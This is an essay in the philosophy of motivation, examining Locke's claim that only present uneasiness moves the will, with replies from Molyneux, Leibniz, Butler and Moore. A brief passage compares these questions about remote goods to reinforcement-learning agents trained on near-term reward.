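# Whether present desires can move an agent toward remote goods, in people and in learned systems

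## What it means for a present desire to aim at a remote good

A man who drinks too much may sincerely admit that his health matters more than tonight's wine and still go to the tavern. Philosophers call this akrasia, which means choosing what one knows to be worse. The seventeenth-century philosopher Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, used such a drunkard to argue that some present discomfort, rather than the greater good in view, moves the will. The man's case is part of a wider problem about motivation. People act on whatever moves them at the time, yet much of what they care about lies years off or is intangible, like honesty.

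A *present desire* is a motive that a person has at the moment of acting. It need not be a feeling. On the most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure, an appearance of goodness, attention or a kind of learning instead. Many desires go unnoticed most of the time. Someone may want new skates for two or three months but think of them only now and then, and a wish for a new inkstand could make a man clumsy with the old one without his noticing the wish. A *remote good* is something of value that the person does not enjoy now, because it lies in the future or is too abstract to feel.

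The drinker raises three questions, and they are easy to run together.

Can a motive that exists now have a later good as its object? Whatever moves a drinker tonight must exist tonight, and a healthy liver at seventy does not. Locke reasoned this way about absent goods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*. Yet people make dental appointments six months ahead, apparently for the sake of their teeth.

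The man may want his health only weakly, even though he himself judges it to be worth more than the wine. Whether his desire is as strong as that judgment warrants depends on what strength means. Strength is usually defined by control of action: the stronger of two desires is the one he would act on if, other things being equal, he thought he could satisfy either by a separate act but not both. By that definition, his desire for wine is stronger tonight. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire includes a case that is awkward for the definition. An adult who wants a child to do well is readier to help when wide awake and in a good mood, and when the help will take effect now rather than in a month. Hardly anyone would conclude that the adult cares less about the child when sleepy. The desire just has less influence on what the adult does. So the drinker might want his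 health as much as ever, even if that desire has little influence on what he does tonight.

A motive may do all this at one time and not at another. The drinker's wish to be well may be all it should be at breakfast but lapse by nine in the evening. Decision theorists can work out how strongly a minimally rational person prefers each thing from a long enough list of choices between pairs, but the drinker's choices at these two times would give different answers. A motive can also lapse through discounting, which is giving a good less weight the later it comes, or it can hold for some goods and fail for others. Many people save steadily for their pensions but neglect their teeth.

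Answering yes to one of these questions leaves the next open. A person might desire a distant good, but too weakly for that desire ever to win out over others, or strongly enough for it to win only occasionally. A person can also serve a remote good without aiming at it. A woman who runs every morning because she likes the quiet is probably doing more for her heart than the drinker is for theirs, though she may never think about her heart. Her running serves the later good, but this is no evidence that she has any motive directed at it.

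### Cause and object

The *cause* of a desire is what produces it now, and its *object* is what would satisfy it. David Hume made a similar distinction for pride and humility in *Of pride and humility; their objects and causes*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. When a man is vain of his beautiful house, the house causes the passion and the man himself is its object. Hume argued that something other than the thought of oneself must produce these passions. Both have the self as their object, so if that thought were enough to cause either, it would cause both equally, and because they are opposites, they would cancel. This argument does not apply to desire as it stands, since desires have no single object in common, but the distinction does. Anscombe, in *Intention*, drew it more generally, separating mental causes from the objects of feelings.

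Nine o'clock and the noise from the tavern door make the drinker want a glass of wine within a few minutes. At breakfast, a letter from his doctor seems to make him want to be well at seventy. Both causes act today, and only the objects of the desires differ in date. This description does not prove that a letter can produce a desire for something so remote. It may have produced only a nasty feeling that he wants to be rid of before lunch. Ordinary language helps to hide the difference between a desire's cause and its object. The question "What determined him to go?" can be about what caused him to go or what he was seeking, and interpreters of Locke still argue over which he meant when he asked what determines the will.

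Even the object of an ordinary desire can include a time. In the encyclopedia's example, Nora wants tea, and what she desires depends on whether having a cup or drinking one would satisfy her, and whether she wants it soon or someday. Even "that she drink a cup of tea soon" leaves out a lot, since tea that was stale or contained arsenic would not satisfy her, and "that I be well at seventy" leaves out far more.

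"Satisfying" a desire can mean two different things. In *The Analysis of Mind*, Bertrand Russell argued that what a creature desires is whatever ends its restlessness. A hungry animal roams until it finds food and then goes quiet, so it wanted food. Ludwig Wittgenstein replied that if he wanted an apple, and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, then on this account he had wanted the punch. Baumann's *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* calls a desire *fulfilled* when what the person wanted comes about, and *satisfied* when the person's discomfort stops. The two often happen together, but Annie may eat the ham sandwich she wanted and still be hungry, or eat a cheese one instead and find that it suits her better.

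Wittgenstein's point is hard to answer, and it is the reason for taking a desire's object to be what would fulfil it, whether or not anyone feels better as a result. When the good is remote, fulfilment and relief can be far apart. A drinker's wish to be well at seventy can fade tonight, after a kind word from his doctor or a third glass, and he might reach seventy in excellent health having forgotten the wish. A dying woman who wants her grandson to finish school will not be alive to feel any relief when he does. If the object of her desire had to be something that ends her unease, it would have to be something nearer, perhaps a promise from him, and she would not agree that a promise is what she wants.

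Russell's account is still of some use. Baumann thinks that what quiets a desire plays a part in how people come to know what they want, and that the two conditions belong together in a rational person's self-knowledge. The account also suits creatures without speech. If a desire must state its object in something like a sentence, an animal may have no desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the answer that there is still a fact about what would fulfil an owl's desire for a vole, most likely eating one in the near future.

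### Ends and means

People want some things for their own sake and others because of what they lead to. The drinker may want to walk home by the canal only because the other road goes past the tavern. If the tavern closed, he would no longer want to take the canal. Philosophers call this kind of desire *instrumental*, and they call a desire for something at least partly for its own sake *intrinsic*. One desire can be both. A father wants his daughter to thrive for her own sake, but also because he would sleep badly if she did not.

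Instrumental desires suggest a way for a distant end to influence a present act. In a rational person, other things being equal, the desire to take a step is stronger the more the person wants the end and the more useful the step seems. If this is right, a strong desire to be well at seventy should strengthen the desire to walk by the canal tonight. The drinker is evidence that wanting a distant end does not always strengthen the desire to take the steps toward it.

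The distinction also complicates the question about objects. Psychological hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for itself, whereas their opponents add things like the welfare of one's children, the end of injustice and the success of a hockey team. Even if the hedonists are right, a drinker could want health so that he can enjoy himself at seventy, in which case his end is remote. Or he could want to *do something about* his health because worrying is unpleasant, in which case his end is relief this evening and a healthy old age is a by-product. His behavior might look much the same in both cases, but a pill that stopped the worry would give him what he wants only in the second.

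### Three ways of being remote

A good can be remote because it comes later in the person's life, as health at seventy does for a man of fifty. It can also be remote because it is too abstract to feel, like virtue or knowledge, or because it comes after the person's death, like a grandchild's old age.

Goods that come later in life and abstract goods are hard to be motivated by for different reasons. A later good requires waiting, but the person will eventually be there to enjoy it or regret missing it. Waiting doesn't help with an abstract good, since virtue will be no more tangible next year than it is now. But an abstract good can sometimes be realized immediately. Someone who wants to be civil, and who holds his tongue when a drunk wakes him at two in the morning, is already being civil rather than taking a step toward civility. Philosophers call a desire for something that would count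 as an instance of what one wants a *realizer* desire. The label is useful because talk of ends and means otherwise suggests that every remote good is the last effect in a chain of causes.

A person will never enjoy what happens after their own death, at least as most people think of death. The expectation of enjoying the thing itself therefore cannot sustain a desire for it, though pleasure in thinking about it now could. It can also be unclear whose good such a desire aims at. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, starts from the theory that a thing is good for a person to the extent that the person desires it. This theory runs into difficulty because people desire many things that seem to have nothing to do with their own welfare. Barrett responds by separating a desire's object from its "target", the one for whose sake the person has the desire. A parent who wants a child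 to win an award may want it for the child's sake or for the parent's own, though the object is the same. A desire for something after one's own death can therefore be selfish. A donor who wants her name to stay over the library door for two centuries may want it entirely for herself.

Some goods are remote in more than one way. Locke's drunkard has in view both his health and the joys of another life. A believer expects to be present for those joys, so they do not count here as beyond his life, but they come very late and are nearly impossible to picture.

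### How far people plan and how far they care

An agent's *planning horizon* is how far ahead it works out its steps. Its *goal horizon* is the distance in time to the outcomes it wants for their own sake. Either can be long while the other is short. A chess player may think a dozen moves ahead and want only to win tonight's game. Someone who drops a coin in a jar each day for a grandchild has a goal twenty years off but plans almost nothing, because each day's step is the same.

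How far ahead someone plans doesn't show how remote a good they want, and how remote a good they want doesn't show how far ahead they plan. A chess player who gives up a rook for an attack ten moves later looks patient, while a person who saves money in a jar seems to act from habit. But a drinker who hides a bottle in the kitchen on Monday, and invents an errand for Thursday so that he will have the room to himself, plans better than most savers do, even though he only wants a drink.

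We also can't tell a person's goal horizon from conduct alone, because it depends on what the person wants as an end and what only as a means. If the chess player wants tonight's win only for the sake of a title five years away, her goal horizon is five years, though she could make the same moves if she wanted the win for itself. If the person with the jar has forgotten the grandchild and just likes the clink, the goal horizon is about a second.

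These distinctions also apply to artificial systems that learn by reinforcement, that is, by trial and error guided by a score. *Reward* is the number that a training process gives such a system for what it has done. In the standard set-up, which Barto describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the number arrives one step after the action. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the system chooses its actions. An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which training counts the system's results, such as one play of a game or one trip through a maze (Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*). For agents that run on language models, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, count one complete attempt at a task as an episode, whether it ends in success, failure or a time-out. They use *horizon* to mean the number of steps a task requires, not what anyone attempting it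 plans or wants. Reward comes soon, while many of the outcomes that people care about come late, some of them after the episode is over. Reward is also one cause of the policy, but nothing in its definition makes it something the system pursues. The three questions about the drinker therefore apply here too: can a policy shaped by near-term rewards have a later outcome as its object, can it give that outcome a weight that matches its value, and does it do so reliably?

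## Locke's argument that only present uneasiness moves the will

In the first edition of the *Essay* (1690), before he came to believe that uneasiness moves the will, Locke took the more usual view that people will whatever seems to promise the greater good. By good he meant pleasure, or whatever brings pleasure or keeps off pain. As Glauser explains in *Locke and the Problem of Weakness of the Will*, this implies that if a man judges one good to be greater than another, thinks he could get each by a different act, and is ready to act now, his judgment causes him to will the act that leads to the greater good. On this view, a man who goes to the tavern must think, as he sets off, that the wine is worth more than his health.

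Locke's definition of willing in that edition made the conclusion hard to avoid. He held that to will an action is to prefer it to leaving it undone, and that to prefer it is to be more pleased with it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is hard to see how a man who cares only for pleasure could be more pleased with the act he expects to bring him less pleasure.

### Molyneux's objection

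William Molyneux was a Dublin politician and experimental philosopher who wrote on optics. Boeker's *Locke and William Molyneux* describes how the two men became friends in 1692. Locke's bookseller sent him Molyneux's new book, and Locke thought it had been sent by mistake until he saw that its dedication praised his *Essay*. That September, Locke asked Molyneux to help him find the faults in the *Essay* for a second edition.

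Molyneux raised his objection gently when he replied to Locke in December. He wrote that he could say very little and that two clever friends of his would not venture to alter anything, but that the discussion of liberty was so finely spun that the question seemed to vanish. He objected that Locke appeared to make all sins come from the understanding and none from a depraved will, and that it seemed harsh to damn a man "because he understands no better than he does".

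People misjudge future pleasures and get facts wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks bloodletting will ease his gout. Many such mistakes are nobody's fault. If every wrong choice were a mistake of this kind, punishing sinners would be as unfair as punishing people for bad arithmetic.

Glauser doubts that the objection did as much damage as this suggests. Even in the first edition, Locke thought that people had a duty to look for all the evidence they could find before judging, so he could have blamed the sinner for not looking. But the first edition could not account for a sinner who looked, judged correctly and sinned anyway.

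In July 1693 Locke wrote that he had gone over his chapter *Of Power* again and found one wrong word, "things" where he should have put "actions", and that this had given him a new view of the whole subject. The chapter also mentions this "scarce observable slip" and a judicious friend who had suspected a mistake but could not point to it (section 71). Locke did not explain why one word mattered so much. It probably mattered because people can prefer many things, such as health, heaven or flying, but can will only their own actions, and only those they think they can perform. A man can therefore prefer health without ever willing anything that would bring it about. Will and desire can even conflict. Locke imagines someone he cannot refuse asking him to persuade a third person of something, and he hopes, even as he speaks, that he will fail (section 30).

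In the second edition, published in 1694, Locke wrote that the uneasiness of desire, "fixed on some absent good", "immediately" determines the will (33). When a person feels several uneasinesses at once, the most pressing one ordinarily determines the will, provided he thinks he can get rid of it then (40). Locke says "ordinarily" because he thinks people can suspend a desire while they consider it. He also makes an exception for continuing what one is already doing, where the motive is present satisfaction (29).

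Much of Locke's new theory rests on a difference between pains and absent goods. Every pain comes with an equal desire to be rid of it, but a person may desire an absent good less than its acknowledged greatness warrants, or not at all (31). Locke offers four arguments that uneasiness, rather than the greater good, moves the will.

### The poor man and the drunkard

Locke's first argument is from experience. He writes that a man who is convinced that plenty is better than poverty will still do nothing to escape poverty as long as he is content with it, and so feels no uneasiness (35). If the greater good in view determined the will, the man's belief that plenty is better would move him to act. Since it does not, Locke concludes that the greater good in view does not determine the will.

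Locke's example of the poor man is meant to refute the first edition's view that the greater apparent good determines the will. It does so if the man is as Locke describes him, but he may not be. A poor man can think that comfort is better than penury, but that comfort together with thirty years of getting up at five is worse. If he then stays poor, he is following the greater good as he sees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this objection by describing a man who recognizes that he would be happier if he worked his way to greater wealth and still does not work, and surely there are such people.

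Locke's example of the poor man may not show that people fail to act because they lack uneasiness. Locke defines desire as uneasiness at the absence of some good, so a man who feels no uneasiness about his poverty has, by definition, no desire to leave it. If his inaction is our only evidence that he feels none, the example shows only that people do not pursue what they do not want. To show more, Locke needs a way to detect uneasiness without relying on what people do. He thinks readers can find it by looking into themselves. Some will find what he describes, but others will remember getting out of a comfortable chair to see a rainbow and will not remember any discomfort before they got up.

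The drunkard is a better example because he already knows what drinking is doing to him. He sees his health decaying and his estate wasting, and he expects disgrace, disease and eventually the lack even of drink. He admits that the least of the goods he is losing is far greater than a glass of wine and the idle chat of what Locke calls a "soaking club". Between bouts he resolves to reform. But at the usual hour he misses his companions and joins them again, promising himself that it is the last time. Each visit makes the next one harder to resist. Locke quotes Ovid's Medea, who sees and approves the better course but follows the worse, and suggests that his own theory may be the only one that easily explains this.

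Locke argues that present uneasiness best explains the drunkard's behavior, and this is a fair argument against the first edition of his Essay, which held that the greater good determines the will. Someone could still reply that the drunkard changes his mind about what is best each evening and changes it back in the morning. Locke could hardly rule this out in every case, since he allows that near pleasures look larger than distant ones. But he says that this man is aware of what he will lose even as he goes to drink. Someone who takes a second slice of cake while saying that it is a mistake is in the same state.

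Glauser argues that the drunkard is less divided than he looks. Locke later told the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch that just before willing an act, a person judges that it is better here and now, and that the will never goes against this judgment. So the drunkard does not will one act while judging at that moment that another would be better. Instead, his desires conflict with his judgment about the two goods, because he thinks health is the greater good but wants the wine more. Glauser calls this a relatively mild form of akrasia.

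Even so, the case does not show that only uneasiness can move the will. Locke can say that shame or fear, which he counts as kinds of uneasiness (39), moves the drunkard to make his resolutions, and for a man with a hangover that is plausible. But then the case shows only that a strong uneasiness outweighed a weak one, not whether a good that caused no uneasiness would have had any influence.

Locke adds that God gave people hunger and thirst so that they would keep themselves alive (34). If merely contemplating the good of food had been enough to make them eat, he argues, those pains would have had no point, and there might have been little or no pain in the world. This argument is not very convincing. Infants and cattle also get hungry, though they don't contemplate the good of food. An adult may need hunger as a sign that it is time to eat, even if he values food highly.

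### Pain as a bar to happiness

Locke next tries to explain why experience comes out as it does (36). His argument has four steps:

1. The will can settle on only one action at a time.
2. In all their actions people aim at happiness.
3. Nobody thinks himself happy, or on the way to happiness, while he feels any uneasiness, because even a little pain spoils the pleasures he has.
4. So getting rid of pain is the first step toward happiness, and as long as any pain is left, the will turns to that.

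It is hard to believe that any pain at all prevents happiness, since a bride with a blister can be happy. In section 42, which Glauser quotes, Locke uses "happiness" in two senses. In its full extent it is the utmost pleasure we are capable of, and in its lowest degree it is as much ease and present pleasure as a person needs to be content. The blister keeps the bride from the utmost pleasure, but so does the lack of a better band at her wedding. So if happiness means the utmost pleasure, missing pleasures should move the will just as pains do, and if it means contentment, a small pain need not prevent it.

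Locke replies that all present pain is part of our present misery, but the absence of a good is part of it only if we take that good to be a necessary part of our happiness. Otherwise everyone would be infinitely miserable, because there are infinitely many degrees of happiness that nobody has (44). This is persuasive as an observation about how people feel, but it does not follow from the meaning of "happiness", though Locke seemed to derive it from that meaning.

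A step can also be necessary without coming first. A house needs a roof, but builders put it on near the end. People play through a headache to finish a game of chess, and they lie on cold ground half the night to watch for meteors. Locke's own example of a man with gout is a problem for him here (30). The man wants to be rid of the pain in his feet but leaves it alone because he thinks a cure might move the disease to a more vital part of his body. Locke can answer that the man's fear is the more pressing uneasiness, and perhaps it is. But the man is still putting up with a pain he has now because of one he might have later, which we would not expect if getting rid of present pain always came first.

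Locke's use of happiness is also odd. He says that uneasiness moves the will first because everyone aims at happiness, which is an absent good for anyone who is uneasy. If aiming at happiness can organize all of a person's actions, an absent good seems to have considerable influence. Locke would say that the desire for happiness is always present, and that anyone who feels uneasy is to that extent less happy (39). This makes his argument consistent, but it also means that people flee pain because they already want happiness.

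### What is absent cannot act

Locke goes on to argue that whatever moves the will must exist when the will moves, because an absent thing cannot "operate where it is not" (37). A good that someone does not have yet does not exist for him yet. Of all the things that might move his will, only his uneasiness is present, so it must be what moves him.

Locke reaches his conclusion too quickly, because uneasiness is not the only thing present. A drinker's thought of being well at seventy is as present tonight as his thirst, so Locke needs to explain why the thought could not move him too.

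Locke anticipates the objection that contemplation can make an absent good present to the mind. He grants that the idea of the good may be present, but he says that until it raises a desire, it is only "the object of bare unactive speculation", like any other idea. He points to people who have heard vivid descriptions of heaven and agree that its joys are possible and even probable, yet would be content with their happiness here.

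This reply answers the objection, but it no longer depends on the good being absent. The idea of heaven is present, and Locke complains that it does not move the will. Only experience can show whether ideas of good fail to move the will, and the people he cites are unmoved by one particular idea, so ideas of other goods might still move it.

Locke says that an idea of an absent good is idle *till* it raises our desire, so he must also think that such ideas can raise desires. If a mere thought of an absent good can produce uneasiness, it is unclear why it could not sometimes produce an act of will directly. Locke does not deny that absent goods work on the mind in some way, but he insists that uneasiness is the last cause before the act of will (33). He may be right, but the fact that absent things cannot act does not help decide whether the idea or the uneasiness comes last, since both are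 present.

Locke's language suggests that he was thinking of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the verbs he uses for uneasiness: it drives, pushes, spurs and lays hold of people, rather as one body knocks against another. But a claim about what causes a desire doesn't settle what the desire is for.

### The joys of heaven

The most ingenious of the four arguments concerns religion (38). If the greater good in view determined the will, anyone who thought heaven possible would be moved by an infinite and eternal good. Riches and honours are finite, and they too are uncertain, since nobody possesses the future. Locke grants that they are more probable than heaven, because it makes no difference to the argument. If a finite good is worth *V* and has probability *q*, while an infinite good has any probability *p* greater than zero, then *p* times infinity is more than *q* times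 *V*, however small *p* may be. (Locke makes this comparison without the symbols, and Pascal had used a similar one to argue for betting on God.) So a person who had once considered heaven would pursue it in everything he did. He could not even think about anything else, since the will directs our thoughts as well as our limbs. Yet people who confess that heaven is the greatest good spend their days on trifles, so the greater good in view does not determine the will.

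Great uneasiness, by contrast, does keep a person's attention fixed. A man in violent pain, violently in love, or impatient for revenge thinks of nothing else while the feeling lasts.

This part of the revision delighted Molyneux. In his letters to Locke, he says he had often wondered why men who expect infinite happiness in the next life would be content to stay in this one forever, and that section 44 had answered the question for him.

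A believer who plays cards has not chosen cards over heaven unless he thinks playing will keep him out of heaven. If he means to repent at sixty, he may think he can have both. His plan is probably foolish, but it still aims at the greater good. Other people may say out of politeness or habit that heaven is possible, but give it no real weight when they act. To support his argument, Locke would need to find people who truly believe that a trifle puts heaven at risk and choose the trifle anyway, and no doubt some exist.

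Even then, Locke would have refuted only the claim that the greatest good in view always determines the will. Someone could still hold that the thought of a good exerts some pull on the will, which varies with how clear the thought is and how near the good seems, and which is sometimes outweighed. Locke's careless believers are consistent with that view. His four arguments are much stronger as objections to the theory he gave up than as support for the one he replaced it with, and his most careful early critic took advantage of this.

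### Leibniz on disquiet that does not hurt

Leibniz worked through the *Essay* section by section in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue he finished in 1704. He held it back when Locke died that year, and it was not published until 1765. He knew the *Essay* best in Pierre Coste's French translation, which renders "uneasiness" as *inquiétude*, or disquiet, and he liked the word. He remarked that Germans call the balance of a clock its *Unruhe*, which also means disquiet, and that the human body is never perfectly at rest either.

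Leibniz denied that disquiet has to hurt. He thought that everyone has countless perceptions too slight or confused to notice, and inclinations that go with them. A man out for a walk turns left at the end of a lane without knowing why, because something in his body or surroundings made left a little more comfortable. According to Leibniz, desires begin as urgings of this kind. They are the rudiments of pain, or half-pains, and they move people without making them miserable. Overcoming them one after another can even add up to a real pleasure, as it does when someone with a good appetite eats dinner.

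This takes care of the man who got up to see the rainbow. He felt no discomfort, but he may have had an inclination that he did not notice. The trouble is that it also takes away Locke's evidence. Locke told his readers to look into themselves, and nobody can see by looking what is too slight to notice. Nor can the man at the window tell whether a hidden inclination got him out of his chair or simply the thought of a rainbow. (Whether a desire has to be a passing state of this sort at all, felt or unfelt, is a further question.)

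Leibniz also had his own explanation of the drunkard. He observed that people do much of their thinking in words, just as someone doing algebra moves letters about without picturing the lengths they stand for. Such reasoning can reach the right answer without stirring any feeling. Most of what people think about God, virtue and future happiness is like this, and it cannot outweigh a pleasure they actually sense. The drunkard senses what is good about the wine, but he knows the good of health only as words he could recite. So he still follows the good as he perceives it, but he perceives very little of the greater good.

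Leibniz's explanation, that remote goods fail to move us because we think of them too weakly, is a serious rival to Locke's. It covers the same cases and keeps much of Locke's first-edition view. Locke had said that people had lively pictures of heaven, but Leibniz would have doubted how lively they were, with some reason, since nobody has seen heaven. Health is a better test. A man who nursed his father through liver failure knows about it from more than words, and some such men drink. If they drink while the memory is fresh, weak thinking cannot be the whole explanation. More often, though, the two accounts are hard to tell apart, because a vivid thought of liver failure usually frightens the person who has it. If he then puts down his glass, Leibniz can attribute this to the vividness of the thought and Locke to the fright. Deciding between them would require a vivid thought that moved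 someone without troubling him at all, and the place to look for one is among pleasant thoughts.

### The good itself, or relief from wanting it

Even if Locke is right that some uneasiness always comes just before the will acts, it is unclear whether the uneasy person wants the good he lacks or only wants to stop feeling the lack.

Locke's text is ambiguous about whether desire aims only at removing uneasiness or also at some further good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the desire that accompanies an uneasiness is a desire to remove that uneasiness. Much in Locke supports this reading. He writes that the will always chooses next to remove pain, as long as there is any (36), and that weighing one desire against another is a matter of "which uneasiness first removed" (46). But he also says that the absent good on which desire is fixed may be either negative, like ease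 for a man in pain, or positive, like the enjoyment of a pleasure (33). Glauser emphasizes this distinction. When pain gives rise to the desire, the good desired is ease, but getting a positive good, such as knowledge, is more than getting ease.

The difficulty arises partly because Locke never settled how uneasiness and desire are related. In section 31 alone, he calls uneasiness desire, says that desire always accompanies it, and says that pain causes desire. Glauser, following Jonathan Bennett, finds that Locke hesitates over whether uneasiness is the desire itself, its cause or its effect. If uneasiness causes the desire, the desire can have an object of its own, but if they are the same thing, it is easier to make the mistake of thinking that the person must want both to end.

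Suppose a free pill could take away a desire, along with any uneasiness that belongs to it, and change nothing else. Someone who wants only relief should be as glad to get the pill as to get the thing he was missing, and should prefer the pill if the thing is expensive.

Locke's claim that we act to remove a present uneasiness is exactly right for a headache, because the headache is the uneasiness and a pill is what one wants. His drunkard might also take a pill that removed his uneasiness, since in his better hours he would probably very much like not to miss his drinking companions at nine o'clock. But if he takes it because he wants to be well, he is pursuing a remote good, and relief is only his means to it.

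To show how strong the uneasiness of desire can become, Locke quotes Rachel's cry in Genesis, "Give me children ... or I die" (32). Rachel badly wants a positive good. If she took the pill, she would stop suffering that afternoon, but she would have no children and would not mind. It is hard to imagine her accepting this as an answer, even though she says that the wanting is killing her. If relief were all she wanted, she ought to accept the pill at once, because Locke's rule is that the most pressing uneasiness a person can then remove ordinarily determines the will (40), and the pill would remove hers sooner than having a child would.

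So she wants more than relief, but her refusal does not show exactly what. She may want children as a means to pleasures beyond the end of her longing. Locke could accept this, because his agents aim at happiness and, as Glauser notes, he considers complete relief from pain mere contentedness. A woman who aims at happiness has a reason to refuse a pill that would leave her merely content. We need a different argument to establish whether people ever want a thing for itself, rather than for their own pleasure or relief.

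In the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), the English clergyman Joseph Butler argued against people who traced everything anyone does to self-love. He said that particular appetites have external things as their objects, as hunger has food. Eating is pleasant because food suits an appetite the eater already has, and without that appetite, eating bread would be no more pleasant than swallowing a stone. The pleasure depends on the desire, so the desire cannot have been a wish for that pleasure.

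Butler's point about pleasure applies even better to relief. A person can get relief from wanting wine only if he wants wine. So wanting wine cannot just be wanting relief from that want. There must be a desire for the wine itself, or there would be nothing to want relief from.

It does not follow that every desire is like this. People often enjoy things they had never wanted. A woman passes a lilac, likes the smell, and goes the same way the next day for the pleasure of smelling it again. And a man who craves a drink every night may get so tired of the craving that he wants it to end more than he wants the drink. Butler's argument allows for both cases and rules out only the view that every desire is a desire for relief from another.

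In section 42 of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore considered his desire for a glass of port. The thought of drinking it pleases him now, and this present pleasure helps to produce the desire. Moore was ready to admit that such a pleasure is among the causes of every desire. But a pleasant thought is not the same as the thought of a pleasure, and only someone who has the thought of a pleasure can desire pleasure. Even when Moore does think of the pleasure to come, the port must be part of what he wants, or his desire might just as well lead him to drink wormwood.

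The same distinction between a desire's cause and its object helps Locke if we replace pleasure with discomfort. The painful thought that she has no children can cause Rachel's desire without making comfort its object. Her uneasiness must also involve the thought of children, since otherwise nothing would make it about children rather than dinner.

The example is harder for Locke to explain in another respect, because what moves Moore is pleasant. If the pleasant thought of port can move him to go to the decanter, then uneasiness is not the only present thing that moves the will. Locke did consider joy. He said that people keep up the actions on which an enjoyment depends because they desire to continue it and fear losing it (39), and he would presumably say that Moore is slightly uneasy until the glass is in his hand. Some people are, but someone who hums while packing for tomorrow's picnic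 shows no sign of uneasiness. Locke himself allows that present satisfaction is a motive for carrying on with what one is doing (29), and it is not clear why it could never move people to start something too.

### In Locke's favour

None of this is a reason to go back to the first edition, because Locke was right that a person can acknowledge a good, judge its size correctly, and hardly want it. Perhaps his best example is two men with nothing wrong with them, one who lives for study and one who lives for good food (43). Each admits that the other's pursuit brings great pleasure, and each is quite satisfied without it. Then the scholar gets hungry and eats whatever wholesome food comes his way, while the epicure sits down to study because he is ashamed of his ignorance or hopes to impress his mistress. Each now feels a want he didn't feel before, though he need not have changed his mind about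 the other's pleasures.

Locke was also right to ask for a present cause. It would be very strange if health at seventy could move a man today without any thought or feeling in him. But Locke wrongly supposed that only uneasiness could be that cause.

Locke is right that pain moves people more readily than the mere lack of a good. A man will get out of bed at night because of a toothache, but not because he never learned Greek. Locke says that hunger, thirst, heat, cold and tiredness keep coming back, and that people also acquire an itch for honour, power or riches, which leaves very little of life free for "remoter absent good" (45). Leibniz and Moore give reasons to doubt that uneasiness is always what moves us, but not much reason to doubt that it usually moves us before a remote good does.

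How much of Locke's theory is true depends on what "uneasiness" covers. If it covers every present motive toward something absent, including pleasant and unnoticed ones, then only uneasiness sets people on a new course, more or less by definition. If it means discomfort that people feel, the theory makes a substantive claim about them, and the man at the window and the woman packing for her picnic are evidence that the claim is not always true. The version easiest to defend is that felt discomfort is a very common and very strong cause of action, and that the desires it causes can still be for absent goods.

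Locke's account answers the first half of Molyneux's complaint by explaining how a man can do wrong while knowing better, so that not every sin is a misunderstanding. It answers the second half, about blame, less well. The drunkard doesn't choose how badly he misses his friends in the evening, and if that feeling sent him to the tavern, he may seem no more at fault than the man who believed in bloodletting. Locke replied that the drunkard could have held back his desire long enough to consider the consequences of acting on it.

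## How examination turns an acknowledged good into a desire

Locke's reply works only if people can change what they want, and he thinks they can. Someone who admits that a thing is good but hardly wants it can come to want it more by giving it due consideration (46). This is *examination*, which means considering the good, its consequences and its place in one's happiness before acting. People make time for it by *suspension*, or holding a desire back from action so that they can consider its object.

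Locke argues that only present uneasiness moves the will, so in his view examination can move it only by producing a new uneasiness. He explains how this happens in sections 45 to 47 of his chapter.

Locke begins with the daily wants that leave little of life free for absent goods. These wants crowd out any good that a person lacks but doesn't miss, however sincerely he admits its worth. He can change this by contemplating the good, which Locke says he must do repeatedly. Contemplation brings the good nearer to his mind and gives him some *relish* of it, Locke's word for a taste for something or a pleasure in it. A desire comes with the relish. Because a desire is an uneasiness, he now minds the lack of the good, and the desire "stands upon fair terms with the rest" (45). It will move his will in its turn if it presses hard enough.

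Fair terms are all that Locke promises. The new desire may still lose.

Locke says little about how contemplation produces a relish. His best hint is his complaint that people judge pleasures as they judge objects at a distance, taking the near ones for the larger (63). The remedy is to consider a future good or evil as if it were present. Locke thinks that nobody would touch wine if the sick stomach and aching head came as soon as he put down the glass, so a man about to drink should think of the headache as coming with the wine. Psychologists have since tested whether vivid imagining changes what people choose. But a person can also come to want a thing by concluding that he cannot be happy without it (60), which need not involve picturing it. A singer who learns that she will lose her voice unless she rests it for a month may want the rest badly without imagining anything in particular.

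Locke also claims that examination can raise our desires "in a due proportion to the value" of the good (46). Contemplation alone cannot ensure this, since a man who spends a week contemplating a slight will want an apology far more than it is worth. Comparison may correct him, and Locke does tell people to look at the objects of their desires on all sides and weigh them against one another (47). But Locke gives no reason to think that a desire stops growing when it reaches the right size, so it is safer to say only that examination pushes desires in the right direction.

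Examination can also supply missing facts or help a judgment already made produce a desire, and these two functions are easy to confuse. *Locke's Diagnosis of Akrasia Revisited* (Rickless and Moauro, 2024) contrasts Locke's drunkard with a man who sincerely believes that drinking will do him little harm. The second man lacks facts that he may find if he looks. Locke's drunkard already has the facts, and according to Rickless and Moauro, he needs to let his judgment produce a strong desire.

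### Standing still and consulting a guide

Locke compares suspending a desire to standing still when we are unsure of the way, examination to consulting a guide, and willing what the examination recommends to following the guide's directions (50).

Locke argues that being guided by reason does not make a person less free. A man may not care whether he lifts his hand or lets it rest, he says, but it would be a defect in him if he still didn't care when he saw a blow coming at his head (48). He adds that if liberty meant escaping the guidance of reason, only madmen and fools would be free (50).

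Interpreters disagree about how suspension relates to liberty. Locke defines liberty as the power to do an action or not, as one wills. Leisinger, in *Liberty and Suspension in Locke's Essay*, points out that a kleptomaniac could have this power. He takes or leaves the necklace as he wills, even though he cannot suspend the urge that determines which he wills. Yet Locke calls the power to suspend "the source of all liberty" (47). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this power makes freedom worth having, since the point of freedom is to attain happiness. Leisinger argues that Locke requires more for liberty than his definition states, including the power to suspend.

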